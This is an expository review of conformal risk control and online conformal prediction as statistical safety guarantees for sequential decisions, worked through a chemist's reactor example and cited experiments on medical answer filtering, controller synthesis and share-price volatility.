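# Conformal Risk Control and Online Conformal Prediction as Safety Guarantees for Sequential Decisions

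## Sequential decisions under a safety constraint, and the kinds of guarantee

Conformal methods are statistical procedures that use a record of past errors to set how cautiously someone should use a model in future. The oldest, conformal prediction, works with any predictive model and replaces its single guess with a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance. More recent work applies the same reasoning to actions. A search algorithm or a language model acts, someone observes whether the action broke a safety constraint, and the method tunes a caution setting to keep violations rare. Conformal risk control tunes that setting once, on a batch of past data, while online conformal prediction corrects it after every outcome. The proofs for both hold even if the model is poor. But "guarantee" has several meanings in this literature, and a user who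 confuses them may see far more violations than she agreed to.

### The decision loop

In each round of a sequential decision problem, the decision-maker observes a context, chooses an action, and then learns a reward (how well the action served its purpose) and a loss (how badly it broke a constraint). *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to describe a language model that answers medical questions, where the question is the context, the answer is the action, and false claims count as loss. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the context. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected loss is at most α, the target rate the user will accept.

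Suppose a chemist has 50 trials in which to raise a reactor's yield by adjusting temperature and acidity. A setting is unsafe if the peak pressure exceeds the reactor's limit. After each trial she measures the yield, which is her reward, and the margin by which the pressure stayed under the limit. A negative margin is a violation. The context is the record of her earlier trials. She would prefer no violations but will accept 5, so α = 5/50 = 0.1. Her violation rate after any number of trials is the fraction of those trials that were violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) simulates a similar experiment with 50 trials, in which the inputs are pH and a temperature between 140 and 200 °C, but the constraint is on the reaction's selectivity instead of its pressure.

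Conformal methods control such a search with one number, the caution level λ, and a larger λ is always more cautious. For the chemist, λ could be the margin, in bar, that her model must predict before she will try a setting. If she raises λ far enough, no new setting qualifies, so she also needs a fallback, which is an action, a set of actions or a policy that she already knows to be safe and can always return to. Zhang and colleagues assume a known set of safe settings, which may contain just one. Prinster and colleagues start from a policy already in use, which is safe in a weaker sense because it may sometimes violate the constraint as long as its expected loss stays within the tolerance. If the chemist never leaves the fallback, she meets the safety guarantee but finds no better settings, so the methods try to use the permitted violations instead of avoiding them all.

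### Split conformal prediction

The chemist needs to know how far to trust a model that predicts the pressure margin at any setting. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a four-step recipe for split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction. The steps below apply it with a miss rate of α = 0.1 and 20 past runs that were not used to train the model.

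1. Choose a score, a number that grows as the model and the outcome disagree. The chemist takes the absolute gap between the predicted and the measured margin.
2. Compute the score of every run in the calibration set, which here means the 20 runs she kept back.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, where n is the number of calibration runs and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 20 the formula gives 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, hence the 19th smallest score. Say it is 0.8 bar.
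4. For a new run, form the set of all outcomes whose score would be no larger than the threshold. This set is the interval from 0.8 bar below the prediction to 0.8 bar above it.

For a setting with a predicted margin of 2 bar, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8 bar, which is entirely on the safe side. At a predicted margin of 0.5 bar, it runs from −0.3 to 1.3 bar, so the chemist cannot rule out a violation.

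The proof that such intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time assumes only that the data are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite batch are also exchangeable, even though they depend on each other, so exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution.

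We can treat the 20 calibration runs and the new run as an unordered bag of 21 runs. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, give the central step: given the bag, the new run is equally likely to be any of its members. If no two scores tie, its score is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 21. The new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n+1). Setting k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ makes this probability at least 1−α. The interval contains the true margin exactly when the new score is at or below the threshold, so its coverage is also at least 1−α. For the chemist, the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%.

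The formula uses n+1 because the new run is ranked together with the calibration runs, which here makes 21 scores rather than 20. Taking the 18th calibration score would therefore cover the new run only 18/21 of the time, or 86%, even though 18 of 20 is exactly 90%. With fewer than nine calibration runs, the required position is past the end of the list, and the only valid 90% set is the one that contains every possible outcome.

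The ranking argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors, which produce a high threshold and wide, uninformative intervals, but the intervals still have the right coverage. The argument does require keeping calibration runs out of the training data. A model fits the runs it trained on more closely than it will fit a new one, so the new error would tend to rank near the top instead of being equally likely to take any rank.

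The 90% guarantee is limited as a safety guarantee because it is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over draws of the calibration data and the new case. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. Sets that always cover the first group and never the second have 90% coverage. *Beyond Heuristics*, a paper on predicting the activity of chemicals, describes a model that covers drug-like compounds too often and environmental contaminants too rarely, while its overall coverage looks correct. The chemist's intervals could likewise fail at every high temperature and still have 90% coverage overall.

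The other limit is that coverage depends on which calibration set the chemist happens to draw. Once she has drawn her 20 runs and fixed her threshold, the true coverage of her intervals is also fixed, and it may not be 90%. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates show that coverage across possible calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. In her case this is Beta(19, 2). Its mean is the guaranteed 90.5%, but coverage is below 90% for about 39% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 7%. With 1,000 calibration points, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%.

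### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

A marginal guarantee for decisions bounds the expected loss at the next round, E[loss] ≤ α. When the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is the probability of a violation. The expectation averages over the randomness in both the calibration data and the next round. Conformal risk control gives a guarantee of this kind. If it held for each of the chemist's 50 trials, the expected number of violations would be at most 5, but the actual number could be higher. Even if every trial carried an independent 10% risk, the probability of more than 5 violations would be about 38%. In practice, the trials would share one calibration set, and an unlucky set would raise the risk of all of them at once.

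She wants no more than 5 violations in 50 trials, which is a limit on the violation rate of the whole campaign. A high-probability guarantee bounds that rate directly, in the form P(violation rate ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the user tolerates. Methods differ in what they treat as random. In the version that Zhang and colleagues prove, only the noise in the safety measurements is random, and the reactor is a fixed, unknown function. With δ = 0.1, a chemist who could repeat the same campaign many times with fresh measurement noise would exceed 5 violations in at most a tenth of the repetitions. The guarantee sets no limit on violations in those campaigns, so all 50 trials could be unsafe. The expected violation rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, nearly twice the target of 0.1.

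A pathwise guarantee is not probabilistic. It keeps the violation rate at or below α on every possible sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound for a campaign of fixed length with noise-free safety measurements. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, had earlier proved a long-run version for prediction sets. Over T rounds, the gap between the miss rate and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/T, whatever the data. Both results depend on adjusting the level of caution after each outcome. Zhang and colleagues also need the safe fallback, because no adjustment could limit the violation rate if every available setting were unsafe.

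The pathwise guarantee holds without exception, but it constrains only the total number of violations, so the risk on a single trial can still be high. For example, a chemist could stay at the fallback for nine trials, make a reckless one on the tenth, and repeat this pattern five times. Her violation rate would never exceed 10%, so the pathwise guarantee would hold, even though an accident would be almost certain on every tenth trial. The marginal guarantee would forbid that risk. Barber and Tibshirani describe the online guarantee as the weaker one because it promises coverage only on average over the stream of data. A user who cares about total damage will want the pathwise bound, but someone about to stand next to the reactor has more use for a bound on the next trial.

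The strictest guarantee is that no violation ever occurs. SafeOpt, an earlier method that searches for good settings using a probabilistic model (a Gaussian process), guarantees this with probability at least 1−δ over the measurement noise, and with certainty when there is no noise. It assumes that the reactor's safety margin is a function of a known type, with a known bound on how sharply it can vary. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because if the margin could take any value at an untried setting, any step away from the fallback might be a violation, and only a search that never left the fallback could guarantee zero violations. Zhang and colleagues accept a target above zero so that they can drop the assumption.

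### Shift from the world and shift from the procedure

The ranking argument fails when the calibration runs and the new run come from different conditions. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* defines distribution shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between training and test data. For conformal methods, the relevant shift is between the calibration data and the data encountered in use.

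Often the cause of a shift lies outside the decision procedure. Gibbs and Candès give as examples new legislation and major world events, which can change how markets behave, and the use of a model in a new environment. In their test on share prices, a conformal method with a fixed setting failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For the chemist, the cause might be an ageing catalyst or a new supplier of raw material, so that the same temperature and acidity give a different pressure than they did last month.

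Feedback shift comes from the procedure's own choices. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) studied it in protein engineering, where a scientist trains a model on measured proteins and then uses the model to propose a new one. Under what they call feedback covariate shift, the training data come from nature and determine a new distribution, from which the next input is drawn. The law that links an input to its outcome stays the same. Their examples include Bayesian optimisation, the model-guided search for the best input to an unknown function.

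Exchangeability can fail even when the environment does not change, because each decision can depend on earlier results. Suppose a chemist can run a reactor at 150 °C or 180 °C, and each setting gives a good yield with probability ½, independently on every run. She tosses a fair coin to choose the first setting, then repeats it if the yield is good and switches if it is bad. The record "bad at 180, then good at 150" has probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The reverse order has probability zero, because she would have stayed at 150 after a good yield there. Exchangeability requires the two orders to be equally likely.

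In a real search, the errors tend to be in the unsafe direction. Fannjiang and colleagues describe regions of the input space where a model's predictions are attractive but untrustworthy, and an optimiser that follows predictions will select inputs from those regions. Prinster and colleagues describe the same problem in choosing a policy. Anyone who estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the boldest one that still looks safe will favour candidates whose risk has been underestimated. The chemist's 90% intervals were valid for a new run drawn in the same way as her calibration runs. If she now searches thousands of settings for one with a high predicted yield and an interval that just excludes zero, she is partly selecting for the model's mistakes, so the 90% guarantee does not apply to the settings she finds.

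One advantage of feedback shift over shift from the world is that its source can be inspected. The chemist does not know how the reactor will respond at a new setting, but she can calculate how likely her algorithm is to choose that setting and how likely her old routine was to choose it. Fannjiang and colleagues restore coverage by using the ratio of these two probabilities to reweight past errors. In protein design, as *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) notes, the right confidence set for a protein therefore depends on the algorithm that proposed it as well as on the model and the data. When a catalyst ages, the chemist has no such ratio to compute and learns of the change only from the outcomes.

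## Conformal risk control: setting caution from past data

Split conformal prediction gives the chemist intervals that contain the true pressure margin 90% of the time, but she wants to limit violations. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) extended the method from intervals that miss the true value to any bounded loss that never increases with caution. They proved that a short calculation on past data can set the level of caution so that the expected loss at the next round is at most α.

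### The calibration rule

The method starts from n past cases. For each case i, the user must be able to work out L_i(λ), the loss that the case would have produced at caution level λ. This loss may never rise as λ rises and may never exceed a known bound B. There must also be a most cautious level, λ_max, at which the loss is at most α in every case. The rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

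(n/(n+1)) × (average calibration loss at λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

If no level passes, the user uses λ_max. The formula amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and requiring the average loss over all n+1 cases to be at or below the target.

Suppose the chemist's settings now come from a production schedule instead of her own search, so that her past and future runs are exchangeable. She has 99 past runs that her model never trained on, and 30 of them exceeded the pressure limit. She will approve a new setting only if its predicted margin is above λ. The loss is 1 if she approves an unsafe run and 0 otherwise. Because rejecting a run gives a loss of 0, raising λ never increases the loss.

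With B = 1 and α = 0.1, the number of past violations plus one must be at most 10, so the rule permits 9 violations in calibration. She ranks the 30 unsafe runs by predicted margin, highest first, and sets λ to the tenth margin. The nine runs above it are the violations she would have let through. If the tenth margin is 0.6 bar, she now approves only settings with a predicted margin above 0.6 bar.

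Nine violations in 99 runs is 9.1%, slightly stricter than the target, and the correction is larger with fewer runs. With 9 runs, no violations are allowed. With 8, the imaginary case alone contributes 1/9, or 11%, which exceeds the target, so only λ_max qualifies. She would need at least 99 runs for a target of 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%, which makes the method hard to apply to rare catastrophes.

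Split conformal prediction is a special case of this rule, where λ is the score threshold and the loss is 1 when a run's score exceeds λ and 0 otherwise. The rule then requires at least (n+1)(1−α) of the calibration scores to be at or below λ, so the four-step recipe gives the smallest valid threshold.

### Why the expected loss stays below the target

The proof compares the chemist, who picks λ̂ by the rule above, with an imaginary colleague who already knows how the next run's loss depends on λ. The colleague picks λ*, the smallest level at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α.

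She is always at least as cautious as he is. Her calculation sets the next run's loss at B, the most it could be, so any level that passes her test also passes his. His smallest passing level therefore cannot be higher than hers. If no level passes her test, she is at λ_max, and the same holds. Since λ̂ ≥ λ*, monotonicity implies that the next run's loss at λ̂ is no larger than at λ*.

Exchangeability then bounds the expected loss at λ*. The colleague's choice depends only on the unordered bag of n+1 loss functions, so λ* is a fixed number given the bag. As in the ranking argument, the next run is equally likely to be any member. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore the average of the n+1 losses at λ*, which is at most α because he chose λ* to make it so. Averaging over all possible bags gives

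E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ E[L_{n+1}(λ*)] ≤ α.

One technical condition, that each loss function is continuous from the right, ensures that the smallest passing level itself passes.

A rule could meet this bound by being far too cautious, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the expected loss. If the cases are independent, the losses are never negative and no particular λ has a positive chance of being a point where a loss jumps, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1). In the chemist's case, the expected loss is between 0.08 and 0.10. The lower bound assumes that the constraint binds, since a process that is safer than α even at the boldest setting can have a lower loss. No better lower bound holds for all monotone losses, but when the loss only records whether an interval misses the true value, the gap between α and the lower bound is half as large.

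The average losses in their experiments fell inside this narrow band. In one experiment, a model marked polyp pixels in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987, just above the lower bound of 0.098. In another, a model listed the objects in a photograph, and the loss was the share of objects it left out. With 4,000 calibration images, the average loss was 0.0996.

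### An unlucky calibration set

The chemist's true risk at 0.6 bar, like the coverage of her intervals, depends on which calibration set she drew. If her runs are independent and no two predicted margins tie, the risk follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 90, whose mean is exactly 0.1. But about 46% of calibration sets give a true risk above 0.1, and about 6% give one above 0.15. She will not know whether her risk is above 0.1 until violations accumulate.

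If she wants to be 90% sure that her own true risk is at most 0.1, she can permit only 5 violations in the 99 runs. Learn Then Test, an earlier calibration method, gives this type of guarantee for general losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) used it as a baseline with a 10% chance of failure and found it more conservative than conformal risk control throughout. The choice between the two guarantees depends on how many calibrations the user will perform. A company that calibrates thousands of reactors separately can rely on a guarantee that holds on average across calibrations, whereas someone with a single reactor has reason to accept the extra caution of the stricter one.

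### Controllers from written instructions

The chemist's loss falls as caution increases because a rejected run counts as zero loss. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) uses the same device to turn written instructions into controllers for a vehicle. A language model translates an instruction, such as to stay in the green region until reaching the yellow one, into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing behaviour over time. A synthesis program then builds a controller that provably satisfies the formula. The translation is the least reliable step, because if the formula misstates the instruction, the controller can satisfy the formula without following the instruction.

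Bayat and Jungers's system asks DeepSeek V4 Pro to translate each instruction into a formula ten times. It groups the formulas that mean the same thing, ranks the groups by size and requires the controller to satisfy the top k groups at once, where k is the caution level. The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller and the combined formula does not imply what the user intended. Each added formula can only make the implication more likely to hold. But synthesis might fail at one k and succeed at the next, which would break monotonicity, so the system abstains at every higher k once synthesis has failed.

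They calibrated k on 300 specifications and tested it on 826 others. The baseline builds a controller from a single translation and has no guarantee.

| Method | Chosen k | Issued and possibly wrong | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | – | 22.68% | 88.54% |
| α = 0.10 | always abstain | 0% | 0% |
| α = 0.15 | 3 | 13.49% | 84.55% |
| α = 0.20 | 2 or fewer | 16.40% | 86.33% |
| α = 0.25 | 2 or fewer | 22.89% | 89.54% |

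At α = 0.15, the system cut the error rate by about two fifths and issued controllers only 4 percentage points less often. At α = 0.10, no k from 1 to 10 passed the calibration test, so the system was useless even though the guarantee held.

The bound applies to the probability that the system issues a controller and the controller is wrong. A user who has just received a controller cares about the error rate among issued controllers. At α = 0.15, that rate is 13.49/84.55, or about 16%, which is above the 15% target. Some of the controllers counted as errors may still behave correctly, because the loss counts a failed implication even when the vehicle does what the user meant. Similarly, if the chemist's threshold would have approved 45 of the 99 past runs, 9 violations are about 9% of all runs but 20% of the approved ones.

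### When more caution can raise the loss

She cannot calibrate that second percentage directly, because it is not monotone in λ. If raising λ removes only safe runs, the share of unsafe runs among those she still approves goes up. The same problem arises when a filter removes doubtful claims from a medical answer. Suppose an answer makes four claims, and the only false one is the one the model is most confident in. With a lenient filter that keeps all four, 25% of the retained claims are false. A stricter filter that keeps only the most confident claim raises this to 100%, and an even stricter filter removes every claim and brings the loss to zero.

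In such cases the chemist is still at least as cautious as her imaginary colleague, but the proof fails because her greater caution no longer implies a smaller loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses for which the rule's expected loss is arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the target. They fix this by replacing each loss at λ with the largest loss that the same case would produce at λ or any more cautious level. The new losses are monotone, so the guarantee holds again, but they can be much larger. For example, the medical answer above would count as 100% false even under the lenient filter.

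Prinster and colleagues changed the search instead of the losses. Their generalised rule chooses the smallest λ for which the corrected average is at most α both at that λ and at every more cautious level. In effect, the search starts at the safe end, moves towards bolder settings, and stops when the average first exceeds α. The standard rule may accept a bold setting where the average dips below α, even if the average is above α at some more cautious levels. The two rules agree when the losses are monotone.

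Their bound has an extra term:

E[loss] ≤ α + Kε.

K is the most that any loss can change per unit of λ, and ε limits how far the chosen λ moves, on average, when one calibration case replaces another. The term Kε comes from the last step of the proof. Given the bag of n+1 cases, the average loss is at most α at every fixed level from the colleague's choice upwards. But the level that the rule selects depends on which case in the bag is the unseen one. Replacing it with a fixed level shifts λ by at most ε on average, which changes the average loss by at most Kε. If K is 2 and ε is 0.005, a target of 0.10 becomes a guarantee of 0.11. A user who knows K can lower the target in advance to make up the difference.

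Prinster and colleagues tested the rule on MedLFQA, a set of medical question-answering benchmarks. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, and GPT-4o split them into separate claims. Each claim was labelled true or false by comparison with reference answers. The caution level was the confidence a claim needed to be kept, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. Over 25 random splits, the generalised rule held the average loss at or below every target they tried. It also kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test and the monotone remedy, and often many more. The monotone remedy did worse because it takes the worst case separately for every answer, while the generalised rule uses only the average over answers.

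This result supports the rule more than the theorem. The loss is the share of false claims in an answer, which jumps whenever a claim drops out. It therefore has no finite K, and the bound does not apply unless the user smooths the loss first.

Angelopoulos proved a related result in a different way. He kept the simple search for the smallest passing λ and asked how much the choice depends on any one case. He compared an algorithm that chooses λ from n cases with a reference algorithm that also sees the next case, for n+1 in total. The first algorithm is β-stable if its average loss on that next case is at most β higher than the reference algorithm's. If the reference algorithm's expected loss is at most α − β, the first algorithm's is at most α. For monotone losses β is zero, which gives the original theorem.

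The limit on β, the excess over α, depends on what the user is willing to assume. For arbitrary bounded losses on a grid of caution levels, with independent data and a level at which the loss is always zero, the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is slow. With 1,000 cases and 101 levels, the formula allows an excess of about 0.075, so a target of 0.10 would guarantee only 0.175. If the losses change smoothly and their average crosses α steeply, without coming close to α again at any less cautious level, the excess shrinks as 1/(n+1).

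Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data, and in his tests it was far smaller than the worst case. In one test, an image classifier abstained when its confidence was low, and the goal was 90% accuracy on the answers it gave. He assigned a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one and α to an abstention, because the expected loss is then at most α exactly when the error rate among the answers given is at most α. The chemist could use the same losses to control the share of unsafe runs among those she approves. With 1,000 calibration images, the estimate of β was 0.006, and accuracy was just under 90% without a correction and just over 90% with one. In a polyp test with 500 images, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that were not polyp, β was about 0.00007 and the correction made no visible difference.

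However, the estimate has no finite-sample proof, which Angelopoulos leaves to future work. Unlike the generalised rule, his method covers several tuning parameters at once. Prinster and colleagues point out that their rule is always at least as cautious as his one-parameter method and needs a form of stability that is generally easier to satisfy. For a safety case, both results are weaker than the monotone theorem, because the bound is now α plus a term that the user must estimate or assume. It is safer to make the loss monotone if a designer can do so easily, as Bayat and Jungers did.

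### Spending the unused budget

Even for monotone losses, the original rule is often stricter than it needs to be. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, October 2026) shows how to use the slack. Suppose we hold out each of any n+1 cases in turn, use the rule to choose λ from the other n, and add up the losses on the held-out cases. A rule that ignores the order of its data is valid for every exchangeable distribution exactly when this total never exceeds (n+1)α. Bai and Ramdas divide the gap between the total and this limit equally among the n+1 cases, then lower λ until the extra loss on some possible next case would exceed its share.

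Their small example illustrates the arithmetic with two kinds of cases. At caution level λ, between 0 and 1, a high-loss case has a loss of 1−λ and a low-loss case has half that loss. The target loss is ½, and both calibration cases are low-loss.

- The standard rule assumes a loss of 1 for the next case and chooses λ = 0.5.
- At level λ no case can cost more than 1−λ. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, allow the bound B to vary with λ in this way, which gives λ = 0.25.
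- Suppose the next case is high-loss. The three held-out losses are then 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3, a total of 1.35 against a budget of 1.5. The unused 0.15 gives each case 0.05, so λ can fall to 0.2. A low-loss next case sets no tighter limit.

Repeating the last step brings λ down towards 0.125. Every round keeps the guarantee, and no round makes the rule more cautious than the original on any calibration set. The "e" in the title stands for e-values, which are non-negative statistics with an expected value of at most 1. Dividing a valid rule's loss by α gives an e-value, and the unused budget is the amount by which that e-value's expectation falls short of 1.

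On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Bai and Ramdas used a classifier that outputs one class, a group of five or all 100, depending on its confidence. With 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, the original rule had an average loss of 14.21% and output an average of 10.77 classes per image. After 500 rounds, the loss was 14.95% and the average was 8.92 classes. One round recovered 10% to 26% of the available gain, and 50 rounds recovered at least 95%. When the classifier instead applied the same degree of caution to every image, the varying bound of Yeh and colleagues had already removed most of the slack.

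The improvement makes predictions more useful by moving the expected loss closer to its limit, so anyone who relied on the old gap as a safety margin loses it. The change matters most when data are scarce. Where the lower bound of α − 2B/(n+1) applies and B = 1, the original rule's expected loss can be up to 0.039 below the limit with 50 calibration cases, but only up to 0.002 below it with 1,000.

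### Guarding against the worst cases

All these results bound the average loss, which can be the same whether losses are small and frequent or large and rare. A reactor that loses 0.1 on every run has an expected loss of 0.1, and so does one that loses 1 on a tenth of its runs and nothing on the rest. Engineers and financiers often prefer the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst cases. Over the worst tenth of runs, it is 0.1 for the first reactor and 1 for the second.

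Yeh and colleagues control the conditional value-at-risk with the original theorem. For the worst tenth, they fix a number t and replace each loss L with t + 10 × max(L − t, 0). The conditional value-at-risk is the smallest expected value of this expression over all choices of t, so the expected value for any single t is at least as large. The expression also never falls when L rises, so it is monotone in λ. Applying the ordinary rule to the transformed losses therefore keeps the conditional value-at-risk at or below α, as long as the user picks t without looking at the calibration data. However, the transformed losses have a larger upper bound, so the method needs more calibration data. With B = 1 and t = 0, the worst transformed loss is 10, and the smallest usable calibration set at α = 0.1 grows from 9 cases to 99.

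The same work addresses a practical problem with calibrating a finished model. If the model's scores are poor, the rule can limit missed tumours only by marking large areas of healthy tissue. Yeh and colleagues split each batch of training data in two, calibrate λ on one part, measure performance on the other, and adjust the model, taking into account the effect on λ. In tests on tumour images and battery storage, models fine-tuned this way performed better on average than models calibrated only afterwards, under the same risk limits.

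Spectral risk measures, which include conditional value-at-risk, give larger losses more weight. In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) write such a measure as the expected value of the loss times a weight that depends on the loss's rank. They then apply the weighted calibration rule that statisticians had developed for shifted data. In simulations, a vehicle that used the resulting margins to plan around obstacles was safer than one that relied on a misspecified model of the uncertainty, and it computed its plans faster. But the weights depend on the loss distribution, which Eom and Ersal estimate from a separate data set. Their theorem assumes the true distribution, so only the simulations support using the estimate.

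## Online conformal prediction: correcting caution after every outcome

Conformal risk control sets the chemist's caution once, so if her catalyst ages, her threshold may let through far more violations than she planned for. Online conformal prediction adjusts her caution after every round, using that round's outcome. It does not assume exchangeability, but she must learn each outcome before the next round begins. The original version is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021.

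### The update

As in split conformal prediction, the method keeps a list of past scores. The caution level λ_t is the fraction of those scores that the interval at round t must be wide enough to cover. At λ_t = 0.9, the interval extends as far as 90% of past errors did. After the round, e_t is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it. The next level is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(e_t − α).

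With α = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.005, a miss raises λ by 0.0045 and a hit lowers it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so λ stays roughly level only if about one round in ten is a miss. Gibbs and Candès write the update in terms of α_t = 1 − λ_t, so their signs are reversed.

When λ is above 1, the method returns the set of all possible outcomes, which cannot miss. When λ is below 0, it returns the empty set, which always misses.

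### Why the miss rate approaches the target

λ always stays between −η and 1 + η. When λ is above 1 there are no misses, so it falls, and when it is below 0 every round is a miss, so it rises. Each update moves λ by less than η, so it can't go further than η outside the range from 0 to 1 before it turns back.

The rest of the proof is addition. When we sum the updates over T rounds, the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

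λ_{T+1} − λ_1 = η × (number of misses − αT).

Dividing by Tη gives

miss rate − α = (λ_{T+1} − λ_1)/(Tη).

Because λ_{T+1} is between −η and 1 + η, the gap between the miss rate and α is at most (max(λ_1, 1 − λ_1) + η)/(Tη). The formula is the same with α_1 in place of λ_1. If the chemist starts at λ_1 = 0.9, or α_1 = 0.1, and uses η = 0.005, the gap is at most 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000.

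Most of this allowance is for too few misses, since λ can fall much further from 0.9 than it can rise. For safety, only an excess of misses matters. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) bounds that excess: after t rounds, the number of misses exceeds the quota ⌊αt⌋ by at most ⌈α/η + 1 − α⌉. In this example the excess is at most 21, so the miss rate is at most 12.1% after 1,000 rounds and 10.21% after 10,000. The bound is weak over a short campaign. In 50 trials, an adversary could make 25 of the chemist's intervals miss, although she budgeted for 5.

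The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if the model is useless. But it requires a setting that can never err. Suppose the chemist's software capped her intervals at 2 bar on either side of the prediction, and the model was wrong by 3 bar every time. Then λ would rise forever and every interval would miss. In conformal controllers, which apply the same kind of update to actions, the setting that never errs has to be a safe fallback.

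Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the best possible without assumptions about the starting point. In a simplified case with one fixed ideal level and no noise in the updates, the gap in the miss rate approaches the distance between the starting level and the ideal one, divided by Tη. A poor starting level therefore causes a fixed number of extra or missing errors, which matters less as the rounds accumulate.

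### The cost of large and small steps

A larger step makes the bound tighter. With η = 0.1, the chemist could never exceed her quota by more than 2 misses. However, a single miss would take λ from 0.9 to 0.99, and a second in a row would take it to 1.08. For at least the next eight rounds, her interval would then include every possible pressure and be useless to her. With η = 0.005, the intervals are steadier, but it would take 23 misses in a row to move λ from 0.9 to above 1. If the step is smaller still, the method behaves much like one with a fixed setting.

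The best step size depends on how quickly the data shift, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes knowing this in advance as unrealistic. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it kept λ fairly stable while letting it respond to the shifts they saw.

A constant step size has a drawback even when the distribution doesn't shift. A forecaster who knows the true distribution and gives intervals with exactly a 10% chance of missing would expect 1,000 misses over 10,000 independent rounds, with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with η = 0.005 never allows more than 21 misses above that expected number. To stay within this limit, it has to widen its intervals after ordinary bad luck as well as after real changes.

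In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show when a long-run guarantee forces this kind of overreaction. They consider methods whose gap from the target over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as T^(−β) on every sequence, where β = 1 corresponds to constant steps. They count disagreements, which are rounds in which the outcome falls in either the method's set or an ideal set but not both. On independent data, split conformal prediction has about √T disagreements, and no method can do better in general. If β is at most ½, the guarantee allows for ordinary random variation, so a method can satisfy it and keep the √T rate. If β is above ½, the number of disagreements must grow at least as fast as T^β.

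One way to get a smaller β is to shrink the steps over time, in proportion to t^(−(1−β)). This loosens the long-run guarantee, and the disagreements still grow as T^((1+β)/2), which is faster than necessary. Gui and colleagues achieve the best rate with a simpler method. They use ordinary split conformal prediction unless another miss would break the long-run limit, in which case they output every possible outcome. If a hit would break the limit on the other side, they output the empty set. In simulations of 250,000 rounds, this method accumulated disagreements more slowly than adaptive conformal inference at all three values of β tested. The simulated data were independent, and keeping the sets informative under drift remains an open problem.

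Liu tested a similar guard for users who care only about an excess of misses. It outputs the set of all possible outcomes whenever another miss would break the running quota. At α = 0.1, the first nine sets must therefore contain everything. On Californian house prices, adaptive conformal inference without the guard exceeded the quota in every run, by up to 12 misses. The guard removed every violation and made the intervals 2.9% longer on average with one prediction model and 4.1% longer with another. These increases are small for a hard limit, but Liu had scaled the prices to lie between 0 and 1, so even the widest possible interval had a length of only 1. The guard would be a greater drawback where the set of all outcomes is very large or useless.

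### Tests on share prices and election results

In their main experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices, measured as the square of each day's return. Each day they refitted a standard volatility model, GARCH(1,1), to the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years. The score was the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility, and the intervals used the scores from the same 1,250 days. They compared adaptive conformal inference with a version that kept λ fixed at 0.9. Both versions used the refitted model and recent scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of adjusting λ.

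A method can have 90% coverage overall and still fail for years at a time, so they also measured coverage in moving windows of 500 trading days. Even if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss, coverage in a typical window would fall between about 87% and 93%. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the variation that such independent misses would produce, while the fixed method's strayed much further. The adaptive method also worked on Fannie Mae in 2008, where the fixed one failed.

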